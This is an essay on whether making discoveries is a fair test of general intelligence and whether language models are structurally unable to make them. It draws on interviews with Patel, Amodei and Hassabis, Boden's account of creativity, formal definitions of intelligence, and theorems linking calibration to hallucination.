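# Solving New, Valuable Problems as a Test of General Intelligence and a Possible Limit of Large Language Models

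## What is claimed, and how language models are built

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on LLMs, which hold facts from more fields than any one person does. People have argued for years about whether LLMs can use those facts to make discoveries, results that are new to everyone, correct and worth having. Some researchers hold that discovery is a mark of general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do well, or learn to do well, across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks) and that LLMs cannot make discoveries because of how they are built. Others think engineers can add whatever LLMs lack.

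The best-known version of the dispute comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 8 August 2023, Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised nearly the whole body of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and realise that this pointed to a cure.

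Amodei did not have a full answer. He said that the models showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, but were not yet skilled enough for big discoveries, and that scale would change this. He thought biology was especially promising because discovery there depends on knowing many things, whereas in physics somebody has to think up a formula. In February 2025, *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recalled the blog's 2023 quip that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. The post called this "less clear today". Patel had still heard no good answers, though the essayist Gwern Branwen later offered the explanation that models lack anything like daydreaming.

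AI has since solved famous open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 30 June, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel had already told Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, that AI had passed the bar he set in 2023. Patel said that asking for something harder was "total goalpost moving", but he still did so. His candidates for the next bar were thinking up interesting problems and inventing concepts that unify or create whole fields.

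### A test of intelligence, or a limit of the machine

Patel's question assumes that anything intelligent that knew so much would make discoveries, so making them is a fair test of intelligence. Sceptics often add that LLMs fail the test because of what they are. People treat these two claims as one, but neither follows from the other. In 2023 Amodei more or less accepted the test but denied that LLMs must fail it. Someone else could reject the test because most people are generally intelligent and never discover anything. That person could still believe that LLMs will never make discoveries.

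The claim about machines should specify whether the limit is a structural ceiling or an engineering gap. A structural ceiling is a limit that results from the architecture or training method and would remain even with more data, computing power or surrounding software. An engineering gap is a missing ability that developers could add through further training, tools, memory or scale without abandoning language models.

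Amodei drew nearly the same distinction in the 2023 interview, when Patel asked what would explain it if progress stalled short of human level. Running out of data or computing power would be a practical problem. A fundamental problem might lie in the architecture, since some older designs struggle to use text from far back. It might also lie in next-word prediction, because the words that matter most for, say, expert programming are rare, and what the model learns from common words may overwhelm what it could learn from them. Amodei thought none of these was likely to stop progress. For the last, he suggested reinforcement learning, which keeps the language model but changes what it is trained to do. So even a real fault in next-word prediction could turn out to be an engineering gap.

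A language model's failure at any one time could reflect either a lasting limit or a temporary one. Evidence for a lasting limit would be continued failure on problems that people with the same information can solve, even as models get bigger, receive more training and use better tools. The case would be much stronger if someone could also identify which feature of the architecture causes the failure and use it to predict which problems will stay out of reach.

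We can judge a gap in a model's abilities by whether it is narrowing, but it can narrow steadily while the model still scores zero. Amodei described this happening as models learn to add. Correct answers seem to arrive suddenly, but the probability the model assigns to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 long before the model gets a sum right.

The claim that a system "cannot" solve a kind of problem is also easier to refute than to establish. One success refutes it for that kind of problem and that kind of system, provided the answer had not leaked into the training data. A long run of failures only makes it more plausible.

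### From prediction to agents

Pretraining comes first. The model reads a stretch of existing text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a part of one. The training program then looks at the token that actually came next and adjusts the network to make that token a little more probable. In symbols, for a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training lowers the average of

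−log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token after seeing all the earlier ones. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs the model about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 costs it about 4.6. Over trillions of tokens this pushes the model towards imitating whatever people tend to write.

Good imitation takes more than grammar. In Amodei's examples, a model needs the sum to continue "two plus two equals", and it needs to keep track of Mary's beliefs to continue a story in which she leaves something in a room and Chuck removes it while she is not looking.

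To write, the model draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, call this auto-regressive sampling. Sanderson compared it to locking a clever person in a box, passing in slips of paper, asking each time what comes next and wiping the person's memory in between. The resulting essay might well be one the person would never have written. Because the model doesn't always take the most likely token, it sometimes produces improbable text, but pretraining gives it no reason to favour the improbable text that is true and useful.

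Reinforcement learning can supply such a reason. The model tries a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Because the model is no longer trained to match what a person would have written, it can in principle learn methods that appear nowhere in its pretraining text. The difficulty is that somebody has to work out what deserves a reward. As Amodei pointed out, next-word prediction needs no such designer, because the text already contains the right answer.

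The scoring is most trustworthy where there is a checker, meaning anything that reliably scores a candidate answer. Examples include a test that a program must pass, a laboratory measurement and, for mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is a far stricter test than asking another LLM whether the argument looks convincing. Patel remarked to Sanderson that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing. If he is right, an ability that nobody knows how to score is hard to train as well as to measure.

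Finally, developers can use a model in an agent system, where one or more models run in a loop with tools, notes and checkers. The model reads the situation, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. Zhang and colleagues argue that complex scientific tasks need agent systems because prompts alone are not reliable enough for work with many steps. In one of their examples, an LLM plans and runs chemical experiments, and handles unexpected situations better than a planner with fixed rules.

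People use "LLM" to mean a model that has only learned to imitate, the same model after reinforcement learning, or the whole agent system. This causes a lot of confusion. Suppose someone claims that an LLM cannot find out whether its answer is right, and the LLM is asked for the two prime factors of 8,051.

- The imitation model continues the text with numbers that look plausible after such a question, perhaps 89 and 91, and stops. The claim is true of it.
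- After reinforcement learning on sums with known answers, the model will more often write out the multiplication and catch the mistake. It still has only its own working to go on, so the claim is partly true.
- The agent system runs a short program, finds that 89 times 91 is 8,099, rejects the answer and keeps going until it reaches 83 and 97. The claim is false.

One can object that the agent system gets credit here for work that the checker did. The blogger Sean Goedecke makes this point in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* with the example of a random number generator connected to a program that recognises primes. Together they will produce new primes, but nobody would call the generator clever. The objection seems right, but it applies more to some problems than to others. Primes are common enough for blind guessing to find them, but blind guessing would essentially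 never produce a long proof, so when a system does produce one, much of the credit belongs to whatever proposed the steps.

### New to whom, and valuable for what

"Novel" is ambiguous too. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to whoever has it, even if others had it before, and historically novel if nobody has had it before. Psychological novelty matters most to a psychologist, because a child who reinvents a line of Shakespeare has done the same mental work as Shakespeare. A discovery has to be historically novel. But psychological novelty is still useful for testing models, because a model that works out a known result without having read it shows the same ability as one that discovers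 a new result, though it is hard to be sure that the model had not read it.

Boden uses "valuable" broadly, to include beauty and interest. The dispute about LLMs mostly concerns two narrower kinds of value. A result has scientific value if it changes what specialists can prove, explain or predict, and economic value if it makes something people would pay for possible or cheaper. A proof may have only scientific value, a better method for packing a warehouse may have only economic value, and Patel's imagined cure would have both.

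Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at new ideas.

**Combining** means joining familiar ideas that nobody had joined before. Examples are William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and the picture of the atom as a small solar system.

**Exploring** means finding out what the rules of an existing style of thought allow, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along. Most of what professional scientists and artists do is exploring, including most of what Crick and Watson did.

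**Transforming** changes the rules themselves, so people can have thoughts that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

The border between exploring and transforming is blurry, as Boden admits, because even the smallest change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. Anyone who says that LLMs can explore but never transform therefore has to say how big a change must be to count as transforming.

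Sanderson uses a similar division for mathematics. He describes "lightning bolts" between fields, building a new mountain of theory, and raw hustle, which means a very long chain of reasoning with no new theory. Lightning bolts correspond to Boden's combining, and building a mountain is close to transforming. Hustle is probably best seen as exploring at enormous length.

Patel's 2023 question was about combining ideas, and Boden's older work makes it more puzzling. In 2009 Boden thought combining was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, though most people would guess it is the easiest. A program could combine ideas "until kingdom come", but most of the results would be worthless, and picking out the good ones required a rich knowledge of the world that no program had. By 2023 LLMs had something like that knowledge, yet Patel still could not point to a discovery. So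 either the knowledge was not in a usable form, or LLMs lacked the other thing Boden asked for, a way to generate and prune combinations so that many of them are interesting.

### An early sceptic

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, set out the sceptical view in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He was replying to an essay in which Amodei predicted that AI would compress a century of scientific progress into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He wrote that he had been an excellent student but found as a doctoral researcher that he could only invent useless variations on what was already in books. He argued that answering questions and asking them are different skills, and that AI companies were training and testing models for answering. In his view, LLMs had not created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and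 were mostly filling in gaps between things people already knew.

Wolf wanted the kind of step Copernicus took when he put the sun at the centre, against everything he had learned. His other example was CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about for some 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Copernicus changed the rules, but the CRISPR step looks more like combining, since it put a known mechanism to a use from elsewhere.

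Wolf's essay describes an engineering gap rather than a structural ceiling. He predicted yes-men "if we just continue on current trends", and he blamed incentives and benchmarks, which developers can change. Three months later he came closer to arguing for a ceiling. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, quotes him as saying that models are just trying to predict the most likely thing, while a discovery is usually the most interesting thing. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, whether or not it is likely.

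Wolf expected AI to produce, quite soon, a formal proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, and he said in advance that this would not change his mind. He also discounted move 37, the startling move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He considered it a top student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and said the achievement to look for was inventing a game as good as Go. So the mathematics of 2026 does not refute the core of his view, although it has superseded his remark that LLMs had generated no new knowledge. As a better test, he suggested taking a discovery too recent for the model to have read about and seeing whether the model starts to ask the right questions. He called this challenging because most models train on virtually everything people have written down.

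## Is solving new and valuable problems a test of general intelligence?

Wolf's idea of testing a model on a discovery it cannot have read about resembles a better-known proposal from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with every human cognitive ability, including invention. He gives much the same examples from one interview to the next, but varies in what he says he would conclude from a success.

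Demis Hassabis suggests giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it comes up with special and general relativity (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, July 2025). Like Wolf, he would also want to see a system invent a game as good as Go. He thinks a general system should probably manage "several of those things", in more than one domain. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI would need to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, and that solving an existing one would not be enough (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*).

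Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss a version of the test with a 1910 knowledge cutoff that requires the system to produce only general relativity. Hassabis says today's systems would clearly fail. He wants several examples of real invention before he would consider a system a candidate for AGI, and then exhaustive testing for weaknesses. In New Delhi in February 2026, he went further. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying of what he called the Einstein Test, with a cutoff of 1911, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

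The New Delhi version of the test treats one success as enough to show general intelligence. Other versions treat it as one sign among several, which is much easier to defend. The cutoff year also matters, because Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the starting idea of general relativity in 1907. A system trained on everything written up to 1911 therefore has a big head start over one whose training data stops at 1900.

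*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) also ties general intelligence to science, but to how scientists work rather than to the greatest discoveries. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited data and energy. He defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system can decide what to work on, plan and run useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance learning more against using what it already knows. A human scientist can do all of this for a whole career without producing a famous result, so Bennett's standard is well below Einstein's level, though above the average adult's.

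These proposals are attractive because discovery seems hard to fake. A model may pass an exam because its training text contained the questions or similar ones, but that text can't contain an answer nobody has found. Connections between distant fields seem especially hard to fake. Ten thousand topics make about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless, so a system that picks out a good pair seems to understand something about both topics. Hassabis expects such combinations to produce the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years.

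The test can still be faked, though. A system can try millions of pairs while a checker or a scientist throws out the bad ones. Or a company can announce the one good idea and not mention the failures. In both cases the result is real, but it is weak evidence that whatever produced it has general intelligence.

### How much weight the definitions give to discovery

Whether discovery is a good test depends on what it is supposed to test, and researchers define general intelligence in quite different ways. The most ambitious definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

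Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game, a puzzle or a laboratory could be one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
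- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^{−K(μ)} is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. A smarter player also notices when the coins are biased and changes strategy. An agent scores well on the formula by learning like this in a huge variety of worlds, most of which nobody prepared it for.

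The weights favour simple worlds because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. A world that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10^30 times less weight, so discoveries in a world as messy as a biology laboratory probably add almost nothing to the score. Mathematical discoveries may count for much more, because a fairly short program can check proofs and reward them, and Legg and Hutter weight worlds by how complex they are rather than by how hard it is to do well in them. The score doesn't depend on whether somebody else has already found the same answer.

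The formula has well-known problems. No program can compute K exactly, so researchers can only approximate the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Bennett makes the more damaging objection that K depends on which abstract computer runs the programs, so a suitable choice of computer can make any agent score as optimal.

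François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that adding up performance is the wrong approach altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he points out that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and over ways of teaching them, each task contributes roughly

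value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the useful knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the real task differs from the practice. Chollet defines it as

H(solution | practice solution) ÷ H(solution),

where H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, and the numerator is the length of the shortest program that can produce such a solution when it has the best practice solution to start from. If a solution takes 100 bits and the practice solution supplies all but 20 of them, the difficulty is 0.2. If a system can simply repeat in the exam what worked in practice, the difficulty is zero.

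Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Only success in the second kind shows that the developers did not build in the answer. A discovery meets that condition automatically because nobody knew the answer beforehand. But Chollet's measure would give much more credit to a system that made the discovery after reading ten papers than to one that needed ten million. How much discovery counts overall depends on the measure's value term, which Chollet says is subjective.

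Chollet's own ARC puzzles are abstract, designed to be easy for people and hard to memorise, and contain no discoveries. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one sort of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is a fair worry, and it also applies to Einstein Tests.

Other researchers emphasize breadth of ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities based on a century of testing, and give each one 10% of the score. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision,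 hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

Discovery is not on the list. The closest abilities on it are induction, which is one part of reasoning, and quickly coming up with many ideas or alternative solutions, which is one part of memory retrieval. A system could score 100% without ever finding anything that people didn't already know. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose to measure what well-educated individuals can often do, not the combined abilities of all of them.

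Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, which they define as

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

the average performance f of a model M on tasks t drawn from some range of tasks Q. Discovery then counts for as much as its share of Q, which whoever does the measuring has to choose. They also show that models that do better on ARC puzzles are not reliably the ones that people prefer in LMArena, a site where users compare answers. This matters for Hassabis's proposal. To treat relativity as a test of *general* intelligence, one has to assume that whatever produces relativity also produces competence elsewhere. For machines, that needs evidence.

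So nearly all of these definitions center on problems that are new *to the solver*, and none centers on problems that are new to everyone. In Boden's terms, general intelligence seems to require psychological novelty. Historical novelty is useful mainly as a safeguard, because it ensures that neither the solver nor its developer had seen the answer.

### Discovery without generality

If discovery were sufficient for general intelligence, nothing narrow could make discoveries. Hassabis's own laboratory has built two counterexamples.

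AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An average protein could in theory fold in about 10^300 ways, too many for a program to check. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of roughly 200 million proteins in about a year. The predictions were new, and about three million researchers have used them. But AlphaFold can't write a letter or plan a holiday. Hassabis calls it a specialised system in the June 2026 conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces.

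AlphaGo is similar. Its move 37 was surprising and good, but it could only play Go. In the same conversation, Hassabis says that AlphaGo created strategies nobody had seen in at least 2,000 years of play, and that he had been waiting for AI to come up with something novel before turning to science.

People had already done much of the work in both cases. Hassabis looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Finding such a problem and stating it in that form takes a good deal of intelligence, and here people supplied it. Chollet makes a similar point about chess programs. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is decent evidence that they can learn other things. A program may have come to play well in a completely different way, in which case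 much of the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. I think the same holds for discovery. We infer a lot about Einstein from general relativity because we know how people come to understand physics.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough table listing a reply to every possible input could produce any behaviour, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that behaviour is only part of the evidence, and that what we know about how a system produces it should count as well.

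Natural selection is a harder case. Although it has no understanding or aims, it produced eyes, wings and the bacterial immune system that Doudna and Charpentier turned into a gene editor. These solve valuable problems in optics, aerodynamics and chemistry, so one can't dismiss natural selection as a specialist, as one can AlphaFold. But it is slow, working through enormous numbers of organisms over very many generations. Legg and Hutter note that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without much intelligence, and they conclude that intelligence involves adapting *quickly*.

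Luck can also produce a success. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points at banknotes one by one and hands each over if the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the stranger pulls out a gun. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "no" and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, whether or not it succeeds on a particular occasion. Similarly, a chemist may make a discovery through an accidental spill, but the spill itself is not evidence of intelligence.

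### Generality without discovery

Discovery isn't necessary for general intelligence either, at least in the ordinary sense of the term. Most adults never discover anything that is both new to everyone and valuable, but they still learn jobs, raise children, cope with unfamiliar cities and follow arguments on subjects they have never studied.

| Case | Has it produced something new and valuable? | Can it handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks? |
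|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes, in one field | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes, in one game | No |
| Natural selection | Yes, in many fields | Only over vast numbers of trials |
| Albert Einstein | Yes | Yes |
| Most adults | No | Yes |
| Pocket calculator | No | No |

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) compare current LLMs with ordinary people to argue that LLMs are already generally intelligent. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than LLMs provide. They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. But their equal skill at chess doesn't settle which of them would learn the next game faster, which is what Chollet wants to know.

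Hassabis has an answer to the point about ordinary adults. He says we will not know that a system is fully general until it can do everything we know the human brain can do. Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so his work shows what that kind of brain can do, even if most people never use it that way.

This standard is coherent, but it has to apply to language models too. If one person's discovery counts as evidence about all human brains, then one language model's discovery should count as evidence about language models as a kind. Judging humanity by its best physicist and LLMs by a typical chatbot conversation would be inconsistent. The standard also means that no individual person demonstrates general intelligence, since even Einstein and Mozart each did their major work in only one field.

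### What studies of people show

If discovery were a good sign of general intelligence in people, inventive people should do well on intelligence tests. They do only slightly better than others. Kim (2005), in *Can Only Intelligent People Be Creative?*, pooled 447 correlations from 21 studies with 45,880 participants and found an average correlation of 0.17 between scores on intelligence tests and creativity tests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This means that about 3% of the variation in one score goes with variation in the other (0.17 squared).

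*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig et al., 2021) updated this with 849 correlations from 112 studies and 34,610 participants. Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. The average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25, which means they share about 6% of their variation. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37, or at most about 14% shared variation, when researchers ran the task like a test, told people to be creative and scored the originality of the answers.

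These studies are only indirect evidence, because thinking of uses for a brick is very different from making a discovery. Real achievements are more direct evidence. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 people for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1% on mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. Even within this group, higher overall scores were associated with more creative accomplishment later. But the balance between the two scores helped predict the field. People who were relatively stronger in mathematics tended towards patents and science, while those who were relatively stronger in language tended towards novels and the humanities.

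*Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement in the Arts and Sciences* (Kaufman et al., 2016) found a similar split in personality across four samples totaling 1,035 participants. Engagement with feelings, fantasy and beauty predicted achievement in the arts, while engagement with abstract ideas predicted achievement in the sciences. Very few people make major achievements in several fields. Between 1901 and 2025, Marie Curie was the only person to win Nobel prizes in two sciences.

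This rarity probably has a lot to do with time, since it can take a decade to reach the edge of one field and few people want to start again in another. So it doesn't show that the underlying ability is narrow. Still, a person's discovery in one field is poor evidence that they will make one in another, and there is no obvious reason to treat a machine's discovery as better evidence.

Discovery also depends on when someone happens to be working. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, often at nearly the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 34 involved more. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection.

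We can't use lists like these to estimate what share of all discoveries are multiple, because their compilers looked for multiple ones. But the lists suggest that some discoveries come within reach of many competent people once the prerequisites exist. If so, failing to find anything new may mean that others have already made the discoveries that were within reach.

### Many fields, one system, little preparation

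The best version of the test builds on Hassabis's remark about "several of those things". It requires a single system to make discoveries in many unrelated fields without its developers preparing it specially for any of them. AlphaFold and AlphaGo fail this test. Memorising answers, as for an exam, doesn't help a system pass, and luck is a much less plausible explanation for success in many fields.

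Luck is a more plausible explanation for success in several fields when the system makes many attempts. Suppose a blind guess has a 1% chance of succeeding in each of five fields. With one attempt per field, the chance of succeeding in all five is one in ten billion. With 100 attempts per field, the chance of at least one success in a given field is about 63%, and the chance of succeeding in all five is about 10%. Natural selection would pass a test that ignored the number of attempts and how much the checker did to sort them, so a list of discoveries means little unless someone reports both.

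"Little preparation" is harder to define. LLMs are trained on more text about every field than any person could read, so by Chollet's standard they start with an enormous advantage. Chollet wants tests to avoid acquired knowledge for this reason, but nobody can make discoveries in chemistry without knowing chemistry. Perhaps the sensible compromise is to allow general background knowledge and rule out help aimed at the particular problem, such as a purpose-built simulator, a custom scoring rule or a hint about which two fields to connect. Judges would also have to agree on what counts as unrelated, since two branches of mathematics may look distant to a mathematician but require the same skills.

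It would also be useful to change the problem after a system has solved it. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone altered the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. After a system makes a discovery, testers could alter an assumption, take away a method it relies on or supply a surprising measurement, and see whether it can still make progress. This tests adaptation directly and takes much less time than waiting for another discovery.

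Passing under these conditions would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but it would not prove that a system had every human ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). A system could in principle make discoveries in ten sciences and still be very bad at remembering what its user told it last week. Hassabis allows for this by adding tests of consistency. In the Lex Fridman interview, he suggested testing a system on tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw.

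Failing would be much less informative than passing. Almost every person would fail too, including most scientists, so failure can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A more informative test would compare the system with capable people who have the same information and time, on problems that some of those people solve. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 already show that AI can pass in one field, but in that field a proof assistant can check every attempt.

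## Can a system trained to imitate text produce ideas that are both new and true?

When a proof assistant rejects every bad attempt, a success is little evidence of how good the attempts were overall. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation alone produces disappointing attempts. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a June 2026 speech in which he argued that what is good in a generative model's output usually comes from the texts or images it learned from. Really novel output goes beyond that material, and people call this hallucination when it happens in answers to factual questions. Sutton quoted an old researchers' joke about work that is both novel and good, except that "the parts that are good are not novel" and the novel parts are not good.

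The joke is too strong if taken literally, and Sutton's argument doesn't depend on it. Sutton describes discovery as variation (generating different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works and building on it). Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generative model produces plenty of variation, and now and then a variant may well be both new and good. But the system doesn't evaluate what it produces, so the good variant "flickers away and is lost".

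Sutton exempts systems that have some way to evaluate what they produce, including AlphaGo, AlphaFold, AlphaProof (DeepMind's system for formal mathematics) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), all of which he considers capable of true discovery. A language model with search, tools, reinforcement learning or a proof checker can also become part of a discovery system. So the criticism applies to models that only imitate, like the one that gave 89 and 91 as the factors of 8,051, and hardly anyone does research with such a model in 2026.

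AlphaFold differs from the other items on that list because it learned by matching structures that biologists had already worked out, and it doesn't test a protein in a laboratory before answering. Its estimates of its own confidence were also learned from known structures. So a system that learns by matching examples can produce results that are new and true, at least where the examples follow rules that it can learn. Language models do the same on a smaller scale when they correctly add two long numbers that nobody has ever written down together. The harder case is a statement that can't be shown to be true or false by any rule the system has learned.

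### Why good imitation leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result about the hardest case, arbitrary facts. These don't follow from any rule, so one has to have read them somewhere. An example is what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, do follow from a rule, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a language model should get them wrong.

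Their setting favors the model because each training document contains at most one fact, all of the facts are true, and the model produces statements without a prompt. It will still produce falsehoods, for the following reasons.

The training data never contains everything that people might truthfully write. The probability that the next fact somebody writes is missing from the training data is the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but statisticians have a simple estimate:

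MF = (number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) ÷ n,

where n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear once "monofacts". To see why the estimate works, take one document out of the training data at random and look for its fact in the others. The fact will be missing from them exactly when it appeared only once. MF is therefore the fraction of documents that would have been surprising had they arrived last.

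If 10% of the facts people write are missing from the training data, then about 10% of a good imitator's statements should be missing from it too. This is because a good imitator is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with the same probability, and compare the model's total probability for each group with how often people write statements in it. The calibration error, CE, is the biggest mismatch for any set of statements, and runs from 0 to 1.

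But the model can't tell which of the unseen lunches really happened. It has to spread its 10% over all the plausible ones, and far more of these are false than true. With at least 99% probability over training sets, and assuming that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − CE − 300·F/W − 7/√n,

where F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind and W is the number of similar statements that would be false. The last two terms are usually tiny. If half of the posts about lunches describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will make up about half of what it writes about lunches. Titles of published articles are different because CVs and indexes repeat them. Models have certainly invented titles, but Kalai and Vempala blame other causes for this, such as limited capacity.

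The theorem doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, or even on predicting one token at a time. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, looked at how well it describes trained models. At realistic data sizes, the bound depends almost entirely on once-seen facts and calibration error, but the strength of each effect varied so much between models and datasets that they trust only the general pattern.

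A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up calibration. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 reduced hallucination and also made the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam less accurate. Kalai and Vempala therefore caution against reading their result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under much the same assumptions as Kalai and Vempala's, a model that innovates at all will very probably also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent this, and a model is certain to avoid falsehoods only if it repeats what is already in the data.

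This looks like a mathematical version of Sutton's joke, but it depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for lunches but wrong in science, where a chemist who has never seen two formulas can still say that the one with balanced electric charges is more plausible. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the original assumptions no learning algorithm could make discoveries. Human scientists who had only the same text couldn't make them either.

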